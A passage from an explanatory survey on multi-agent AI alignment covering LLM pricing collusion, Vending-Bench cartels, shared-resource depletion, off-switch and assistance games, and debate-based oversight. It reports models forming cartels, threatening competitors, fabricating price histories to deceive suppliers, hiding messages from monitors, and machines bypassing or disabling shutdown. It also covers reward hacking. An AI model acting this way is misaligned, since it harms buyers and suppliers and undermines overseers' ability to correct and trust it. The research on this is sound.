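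Other conditions make high prices hard to sustain. In the 2026 paper *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, only patient agents overcharged, as the shop example predicts. Overpricing fell from 36 per cent with three patient agents to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. When language models faced agents using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method, prices stayed near the competitive level for the 1,000 rounds tested. But when Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices hardly changed, and notes about price wars became more common. The *Fragility* experiments specified exactly how much less a later profit was worth, which may be why impatience lowered prices there.

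*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies using DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the Nash level. Subtracting expected legal damages from profits brought prices close to that level. Adding a third seller that priced at random worked best. Garra calls the evidence preliminary, but the comparison is useful because the warning tries to correct each agent separately, while the other two remedies change the game the agents are playing.

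There is also evidence from real markets that use simpler software. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one. These figures make it harder to dismiss the problem as a product of the laboratory, although we can't infer from them how language models would price petrol.

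### Vending machines with email

In the pricing experiments, the agents could not propose deals to each other. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, removes this restriction in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year and can write to each other. Its related single-player test, *Vending-Bench 2*, scores a model by its final bank balance.

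In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in the Arena and that the price of bottled water had risen to $3. In a later run, according to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell bottled drinks, which cost $1.50 each to buy, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, it charged $2.14 and took so many customers that Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked for its competitor to be punished.

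Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena runs and broke 11 agreements. Sol broke two and Kimi K3, the third model, broke one. This instability fits the shops' payoff table, in which whoever undercuts first gains most. Customers do better when a cartel breaks, but here they saved only a cent.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, another Andon Labs post, describes a proposal to coordinate prices that a better-aligned agent could clearly have refused. It quotes Claude Opus 4.8 considering whether its plan was collusion that might get it reported. The model decided that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and had no rule against coordinating prices, so it raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. A real owner could face prosecution for such an agreement, and would probably not want an agent to treat the absence of a rule as permission. If so, this is an alignment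 failure even in the narrow sense, though it would not be one if the owner wanted only the highest possible bank balance.

In the latest results, reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), none of the three models colluded. All three still deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, made up price histories to use in negotiations. The improvement suggests that developers may be able to train models out of explicit price-fixing, but the three models met in only four games, and earlier results varied from one model to the next. The researchers also acknowledged that the models in the Opus 5 test knew they were in a simulation, and that the benchmark provides individual observations more than a sound basis for comparing models.

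Reading the agents' email would expose a cartel like Sol's, but would reveal nothing in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, where the agents sent no email. Agents can also hide messages inside ordinary-looking text. In one experiment described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, GPT-4 got a secret message past an equally capable monitor this way 26 per cent of the time.

### Emptying the lake

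Agents that share a natural resource have the opposite problem. They cooperate too little, and their own principals suffer.

Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double in quantity, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and after a year each has caught 120 tonnes. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls to 80 after one month and 40 after two. They catch the last fish in the third month, and each ends up with 32 tonnes.

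An individual agent can still gain by taking too much. If one agent takes 20 tonnes in the first month and the others take 10 each, the lake recovers only to 80. To restore it, the group must limit the next month's catch to 30 tonnes, or 6 each. Compared with every agent taking 10 tonnes in both months, the agent that overfished is 6 tonnes ahead, each of the others is 4 behind, and the group is 10 behind.

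*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a simulation of such problems. Its three settings are a lake with fish, a pasture with sheep, and factories that pollute. In the standard version, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes it, five agents running on the same model privately choose how much to take. The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take in a month without leaving less for the next, which is 50 tonnes for the full lake above. Agents can talk between harvests, and a run ends after 12 months, or earlier if the resource collapses.

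Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, and even the most advanced had a survival rate of only 54 per cent. These were 2024 models, so the figure is not a guide to current ones. Later work with GovSim has not always used the newest models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, used GPT-4.1 and other models of its generation.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that newer models that reason at length before answering often did worse than traditional language models in public goods games. In these games, players pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, each coin paid in returns half a coin to everyone, including the player who paid it. All four gain if everyone pays, but each does better by keeping its own coins. Traditional models cooperated about as well as people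 do, while reasoning models frequently failed to sustain cooperation, often choosing strategies that made sense for the individual player but harmed the group.

The result may not carry over to the lake. Careful reasoning favours keeping the coins in a single round of a public goods game. In the lake, it also shows that overfishing will soon leave everyone without fish, so a model that plans further ahead could catch fewer.

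In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents each managed electricity for a household that had surplus solar power by day and needed power at night. Each had a private goal of keeping its own supply running, and none was told to protect their shared reserve. The researchers calculated what a single planner could have achieved, to check whether sustainable use was possible. The agents drained the reserve anyway, which the researchers call self-defeating because it also hurt the agents' own longer-term supply.

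It is hard to see what a better-aligned agent should have refused to do here, since its job was to draw power for the household. To do that job well over a longer period, it needed more foresight and some assurance that the other three would hold back too. Agents in many of the GovSim collapses needed the same things, because even a completely selfish agent there has reason to preserve the resource. These results therefore mix limited individual skill with the conflict between individual and group interests, much as the scores in the delegation model can be hard to separate from outside.

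### Three kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, classifies failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether we want them to cooperate. **Miscoordination** is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. **Conflict** is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals partly differ, as in the case of the empty lake, and it includes any result that is not Pareto-optimal for them. **Collusion** is cooperation where we want competition, as in the pricing experiments.

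To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. In the experiment, American drivers had to move right for an emergency vehicle and Indian drivers had to move left. Although each model followed the rules it had learned, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

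Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become a smaller problem as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' own goals can lead them to the bad result and greater ability may make it worse. Unlike the other two, collusion is impossible to recognise by looking at the agents alone. Two shops that hold their prices at 3 succeed by their own standards, and this counts as a failure only when someone considers the buyers.

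Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning each agent with its own principal is not enough. An aligned agent can do harm alone if it is incompetent or its principal has bad aims. Several loyal agents can also do harm together. In a minor example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The user is happy, but if every assistant does this, the restaurants will be fully booked but half empty.

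Hammond and colleagues concede that if the principals are bitterly opposed, agents that serve them faithfully can do less to help. Even then, they say, people could choose not to deploy agents that would worsen the conflict. Like Dafoe and colleagues, they think pure conflict is rare, and they add that well-meaning people are often drawn into avoidable conflicts.

Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean that a system does what is good or beneficial, as the common-good cars do. By that standard, an agent that overcharges the public is misaligned even if its owner is pleased with it. How much this broader alignment would help depends on how many agents would need to have it.

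In the example with two shops, if one agent refuses on principle to charge more than 2, the other shop sells nothing at 3 and has to charge 2 as well. Restraint by one agent doesn't save the lake, because if that agent keeps to 10 tonnes while the other four take 12.5 each, the total catch is still 60 tonnes and the lake is empty in the same month. Training individual agents not to collude could therefore protect buyers even if some sellers used other agents, but protecting the lake requires a rule that most of the fishers follow.

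The experiments by Fish and colleagues partly support the point about prices. An agent with the profit-focused instructions charged less when its competitor had the other version of the instructions, and the competitor charged even less and earned more. Both still charged more than the competitive price. Because the two products differed, neither agent could take all of the other's customers, so one competitive agent would have had less effect on prices than in the shop example.

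### Cooperation against outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues wanted the field to study four capabilities that a cartel also needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. GPT-5.6 Sol communicated when it proposed a minimum price, and the agreed minimum was a simple institution. The cartel failed so quickly because commitment was missing. Research that made agents' promises more reliable could have kept it going.

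Commitment also makes threats more effective. Suppose one of the two shops threatens to charge 1 unless the other keeps its price at 3. If the first shop carries out the threat and the other matches its price, both earn only 50, so the other shop may not believe the threat. A contract or piece of software that forces the first shop to follow through would make the threat credible, as the toll system did for the two cars' deal. Hammond and colleagues point out that commitments can also protect against threats, because there is less reason to threaten an agent known never to give in.

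In the vending tests, models made several attempts at coercion. Claude Opus 4.8 often threatened competitors with a price war if they abandoned the agreed prices. In one warning to a third machine, it counted an ally's money with its own, writing that "Jordan and I have far deeper reserves". Opus 5 offered wholesale discounts only to competitors who kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war against those who refused. Such discounts also put sellers outside the arrangement at a disadvantage, because they have to pay more for their stock.

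According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other simulations inside the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Having their own agents may not be enough to protect buyers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on online markets in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of shopping agents. Consumers lost money even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

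The same method for keeping agreements could help fishers limit their catch or shops hold their price at 3. In both cases the agents settle on a limit, watch one another and punish anyone who breaks it. Which group should get help depends on whose welfare counts. If the buyers' welfare counts, the limit on fishing raises joint welfare, while the price agreement leaves it unchanged at best and lowers it once some buyers can no longer afford the water.

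## Assistance games: one human and one machine

The fishing and pricing agents acted for principals whose interests conflicted. In an assistance game, the two players are a human and a machine, and both receive the human's payoff. Like debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, the game is a way to align AI with a single principal. It therefore belongs to single-agent alignment, even though its best-known version has "cooperative" in its name.

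In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed a game between one human and one machine as a formal definition of the alignment problem. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from what they do, assuming they act efficiently and alone. The researchers saw two flaws in this. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring that person coffee. Second, watching someone make coffee efficiently doesn't teach the robot things like where to find the spare coffee.

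In the cooperative version, a parameter θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value. Both act and receive the same reward, which depends on θ, their actions and the state of the world. Because both gain when the machine learns θ, the human has a reason to teach the machine and the machine has a reason to learn, without separate instructions.

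An action that teaches a robot well can look like a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose that θ is 0.49 and that the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that inferred a preference for staples from this would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that expects to be taught can infer that the human has almost no preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

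Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker, who tells each player what to do in every situation. This works because both players share one payoff. In the delegation model, collective alignment is 1 by definition.

The players still have to coordinate, since the robot learns nothing from the human making one of each item if it misreads that signal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who must develop such signals over many rounds. Its algorithms eventually achieve at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under a standard assumption about which problems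 computers can solve quickly.

### The off switch

A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

Suppose Ruth's assistant is considering cancelling all her Tuesday meetings. Cancelling them is worth 10 to Ruth if she wants a free day and −10 if she doesn't, and the assistant assigns these cases probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It can cancel the meetings without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the cancellation and wait for Ruth to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

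| Assistant's choice | Ruth wants a free day (0.6) | Ruth doesn't (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for Ruth, who judges correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because Ruth stops the assistant exactly when the cancellation would hurt her. If lightning triggered the off switch instead, waiting would have no such advantage, because lightning strikes regardless of what Ruth wants.

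If Ruth makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 6 − 10*p*. That beats acting at once only if *p* is below 0.4, which is the assistant's own chance of being wrong. In this example, whatever the assistant's chance of being wrong, it should wait only if Ruth's is lower. If it is 90 per cent sure that Ruth wants a free day, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10*p*, so it should wait only if Ruth errs less than 10 per cent of the time.

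If the assistant is fully certain, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 − 10*p*, so waiting is never better, and it is worse if Ruth ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more generally that a machine that is certain of the reward has no reason to defer and will bypass or pre-empt a human who might err.

A machine is sometimes right to bypass the human. The researchers give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the calculation uses the machine's estimate of how often the human errs, so a machine that overestimates this rate will also override adults who are right.

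A machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants may ask when it should act. Suppose answering a question lowers Ruth's payoff by 1, she never errs, and the evidence supports a 95 per cent chance that she wants the day free. Acting is worth 9 and asking is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so the assistant should act. If its designer had fixed its confidence at 60 per cent, it would ask anyway. *The Off-Switch Game* includes no penalty for asking, but still finds that a machine with too little confidence is ineffective and one with too much is hard to correct.

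### When the incentive to defer disappears

The most damaging objection concerns errors in the machine's starting assumptions. Suppose a programming mistake makes Ruth's assistant assign a 99 per cent probability to her wanting a free day, when the correct figure is still 60 per cent. Ruth errs 5 per cent of the time. The assistant calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it cancels the meetings. At the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5. An off switch is most useful when the machine has a fault, but this fault also removes the machine's reason to defer to the switch.

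*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the machine's reward formula has a 10 per cent chance of containing a sign error. In half of the faulty cases, the machine ignores both the human's advice and the instruction to shut down, and causes a loss of 50. These cases make up 5 per cent of the total, so they add 2.5 to the expected loss. The best result in any other case is a gain of 2, so the human expects to lose whatever they do.

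One reply is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. In Carey's example, this raises the human's expected payoff to 0.9, but only if the machine can't avoid the situation in which the button works. If it can, the faulty machine does. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown doesn't reliably help. A large reward leads even a working machine to shut down, and if the reward exactly compensates the machine, a trivial gain from avoiding the button is enough to change its choice. Carey concludes that obedience should depend on as little as possible, such as one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on all of the machine's beliefs about human values.

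Better interpretation of human behaviour can sometimes overcome a bad starting belief. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape the human wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. If the robot assumes that the human is acting alone, a block at the side raises its probability for the right shape from *b* to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). This stays below one half if *b* was below one third, so the robot builds the wrong shape whatever the human does. A robot that expects to be taught takes a block at the side as a signal for the shape that requires it, because a human who wanted the other shape could have put the block on top. The human can then correct the robot from any starting belief, although the proof covers only games in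 which a single action can identify the goal.

Another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that the human's decision is the machine's only source of information in their model. If Ruth's assistant could learn from her diary whether she wants a free day, acting on the diary would be worth 6, more than waiting for Ruth's decision if she sometimes errs. The assistant could disable the switch, read the diary and then decide.

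### What the human cannot see

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine may bypass even a human who never makes a mistake. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code gives both players the following payoffs.

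| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

The human doesn't know which type of code the assistant has. If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which gives them an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. The human then cannot stop legacy code on version 2.0, even though stopping it would be right.

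The obvious solution is to let the assistant report what it knows. If it can tell the human the code type, the human can make every decision correctly, the average rises to 2, and the assistant can always wait. Partial solutions are unreliable. Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication, or a better-informed human, can make the assistant defer less in some games.

In the file example, bypassing the human raises the human's average payoff, so it is not misalignment. But someone who sees a machine avoid oversight may be unable to tell whether it has useful private information or a faulty goal.

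*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that there may be no correct θ to learn. If some human values cannot be compared on one scale, a machine is wrong to assume that a person has a utility function, even if it is uncertain which one. This objection also applies to much of economics, and it doesn't depend on how many people the machine serves.

### Minecraft and beyond

For years, assistance games were too hard to solve outside small examples, because the machine has to plan for everything it might later learn about the goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor. Even so, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies had only about ten or fewer possible goals.

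Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a human build a house in an environment based on Minecraft, a video game about placing blocks, but only the human can see the plan. A standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, apparently because its early guesses were mostly wrong and reduced its reward. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the human's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action.

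With a simulated human, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3 per cent and saved the human only four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that when a player broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the other wrong ones.

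This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a much larger scale, but it doesn't test the off-switch argument, because the researchers measured help with building, not willingness to be shut down. They also did not fully compare assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. They built their simulated human from just 18 recorded sessions with five people. That was enough for Minecraft, but for harder tasks the model of the human may be wrong in ways that bring back Carey's problem.

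Researchers have since begun to adapt the framework to language models. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) extends it to goals that users express in ordinary language and revise as they talk. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) accounts for the effort users spend reading and answering questions, so the assistant has to judge whether a question is worth asking. In its experiments, a language model simulates the user.

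### A second human

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* briefly suggested an extension in which the machine serves several people with competing objectives. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea. One machine tries to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs, but each person cares only about their own, so the game is "no longer fully cooperative".

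Suppose Ruth and Omar share an assistant that can book their meeting for the morning, noon or the afternoon. Ruth values these times at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Omar values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The payoffs come from a follow-up paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Noon has the highest total, 0.8, although it is neither person's first choice. An assistant that learned only their first choices would miss noon, so it needs to know how strongly each person prefers each time.

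If the assistant asks them, though, Ruth can claim to value the morning at 1 and the other times at 0. The reported totals become 1, 0.4 and 0.6, so the assistant books the morning. Omar can exaggerate in the same way. If both exaggerate, the morning and afternoon tie and the assistant tosses a coin. Their true payoffs are then as follows.

| | Omar is honest | Omar exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth is honest | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
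| Ruth exaggerates | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both exaggerate and get 0.3 each instead of 0.4, even though the assistant's only mistake is believing them.

If Ruth were the machine's only principal, she would have no reason to lie, because a false report could only get her a worse time. She would also have no reason to lie if Omar wanted the same times as she did. The cooperation problem therefore appears when there is a second principal with different wishes, even though there is still only one machine. The Cooperative AI Foundation excludes work with one agent and one principal, which includes the ordinary assistance game, where this problem cannot arise.

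Combining the reports more cleverly won't generally solve the problem. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Under this theorem, if a procedure always gives the same result for the same inputs, and each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then either one person dictates the result or only two results are possible. The theorem applies to machines that learn by watching people, as long as the demonstrations matter little to the people giving them.

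They also tested a robot that learned from two people's paths across a small grid. The second person did best by taking the path they preferred when the two wanted similar things, but did better with a misleading path when their wishes differed more. The follow-up paper shows that a computer can find such misleading paths quickly, so the difficulty of finding them offers little protection against cheating. It compares this manipulation to what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had trained Tay to make racist comments by sending it extreme messages.

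The follow-up proposes that machines learn from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them. It argues that Tay would have been safer if it had learned from people's work accounts, where being abusive can get them in trouble. But in the grid experiment, the second person had a reason to be honest only when the demonstration mattered about 100 times as much to them as what the robot did afterwards. Most people want an assistant because it will do far more than they do while teaching it, so this condition will often not be met.

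RLHF has a similar weakness when several people with different preferences judge a model's answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that a person can steer the trained model by misrepresenting how often they would choose one answer over another. It also finds that nobody gains by lying in a limiting case where people can misreport only which answer they prefer, not how strongly. That restriction would stop Ruth and Omar from exaggerating, but it would also hide how strong their preferences are, which the assistant needs to know to choose noon.

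## Debate between two AI systems as a way to supervise one

In an assistance game, the human knows what is good and the machine has to find out, but for many tasks the human doesn't know either. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant whether to sign a 300-page lease, and it says yes. To check the answer, she would have to read the lease herself, which she wanted to avoid. If she rewards answers that seem right to her, training will also favour wrong answers whose mistakes are well hidden.

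Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a set of methods that let people judge AI work they could not check unaided. A second AI system looks for faults in the first one's answer, and Ruth only has to decide which system is right about a particular clause. Both systems work for Ruth, even though their interests are opposed.

### The rules

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the game in five steps:

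1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whichever debater made the most useful true statement.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever the winner gains, the loser loses.

These rewards train both debaters, which can be two copies of one model. After training, the system can give its answer at step 2 and skip the debate. That answer should be honest if dishonest answers kept losing during training.

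In one of the paper's examples, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't rebut this, she loses, and the judge decides without comparing beaches, prices and weather. A debater who switches to a new answer halfway through, such as Hawaii, also loses.

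The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a claim to test in each setting, since a one-sentence lie may take many sentences to refute.

### Sixteen numbers and one check

A judge can sometimes settle a large question by checking one small piece of it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version of their example, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses the half whose count he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until only one number is left for the judge to check.

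| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 for 15, 0 for 16 | 15 |

The judge confirms that each division adds up and then checks whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Wherever she had hidden the error, Bob would have had a false half to choose, because two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total. If she had said six, she could have answered every challenge truthfully and won. Doubling the range adds only one row to the table, so a debate about the first billion numbers would need about 30 rows and still end with the judge checking a single number.

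### The complexity claim

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, to describe how far this can go. Let *H* be a judge that can check simple things quickly. If one AI system offers a solution *x* to a question *q* and the judge checks it, they can settle questions of the form

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

which means that there is some *x* the judge accepts. These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent can reply with *y*, the form becomes

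∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which means that there is some *x* the judge accepts whatever the reply. Each further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow moderately with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. This contains all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a position in Go, if the game has a limit on the number of moves. Two perfect players can settle this by playing on, and a beginner can judge the result by checking the rules and counting the score.

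The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move. It also lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, but we can't design human judges that way. Irving and colleagues therefore call the theorem an analogy, and they list several ways that human judges could fail, such as favouring what they already believe or losing track of an argument that uses concepts they don't know. A debate also follows one line of argument, while many sound judgements require weighing several kinds of weak evidence together.

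*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its protocols, a debater with the right answer has the higher expected payoff even if it can do only limited computation. The drawback, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), is that debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining in advance how and why every part works.

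### When nobody can find the flaw

In the prime-counting example, Bob had to know which half of Alice's count was wrong, and he could find out by counting. In other arguments, finding the faulty part may be practically impossible. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, which they encountered while running debates between people.

Suppose Alice divides a program into 100 parts and argues that it is secure because each part is secure, but exactly one part has a hole. Both debaters have good reason to believe there is a hole somewhere, but finding it would take years of computing. Under the original rules, Bob has to choose one part to challenge. He picks the right one 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, Alice wins with a false answer, without needing to know where the hole is.

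In the version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now only states how probable it is that each part is true. Alice must then choose one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob gives every part a 99 per cent chance of being secure. Under a simplified scoring rule, Alice gains the difference between the truth and Bob's estimate if she names the right direction, and loses it if she doesn't. If she says an estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, which averages zero. Alice has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates and can't, so her ignorance now counts against her.

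This protection also blocks some true arguments. Suppose a second program really is secure, and Alice defends it with the same kind of argument. Bob again gives each part 99 per cent. His estimates are now slightly too low, but Alice can gain only 0.01 by proving it, and from the outside the debate looks almost the same as the previous one. The protocol can't distinguish the true argument from the false one, so it rejects both.

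An argument must be stable to be accepted, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts barely affect the probability of the conclusion. Suppose Alice instead offers 100 pieces of evidence, and the conclusion holds if at least 80 of them are sound. If each has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, the conclusion is at least 95 per cent likely, however the errors are related. To make the conclusion look false, Bob would have to lower his estimates to an average of 79 per cent or less, which Alice could easily gain by challenging.

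Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest prover can win against any estimator if it has a stable argument whose parts it can itself resolve. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable, using not much more computation than the prover. Instability can therefore make the protocol reject some true answers, but not accept false ones. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. Rejecting true answers could still severely limit the protocol's usefulness, because a program is only as secure as its weakest part and arguments about safety often have the form of the first example. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that Alice needs to find only one stable argument, perhaps by testing the program so thoroughly that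 no single test matters much.

### From pixels to people

The first debate experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used images instead of language. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, which was hidden from the judge, a small neural network. One program claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. In these games, the liar had to name its digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the six-pixel games. Debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, whereas a debater using words can invent evidence.

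Two groups published larger tests with language models in 2024. Khan and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not read, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer. A team led by Zachary Kenton used mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone. Some of the benefit in Khan's study may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. That would be useful, but it would not show that a judge can check harder reasoning.

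*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), reports that Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other oversight games in 2025. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but all four games succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally. In three of the five pairings, adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with consultancy, mainly because judges accepted fewer incorrect solutions. In the other two, it made no difference. The critic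 helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but the result makes sense because a judge has little to learn from a critic that is no better at the task.

These tests used debate to judge answers from models that had finished training. The proposal was to use debate during training, when a model has many chances to learn what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge rewarded the model if the solution seemed correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the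 model criticised the solution first. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes went to the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

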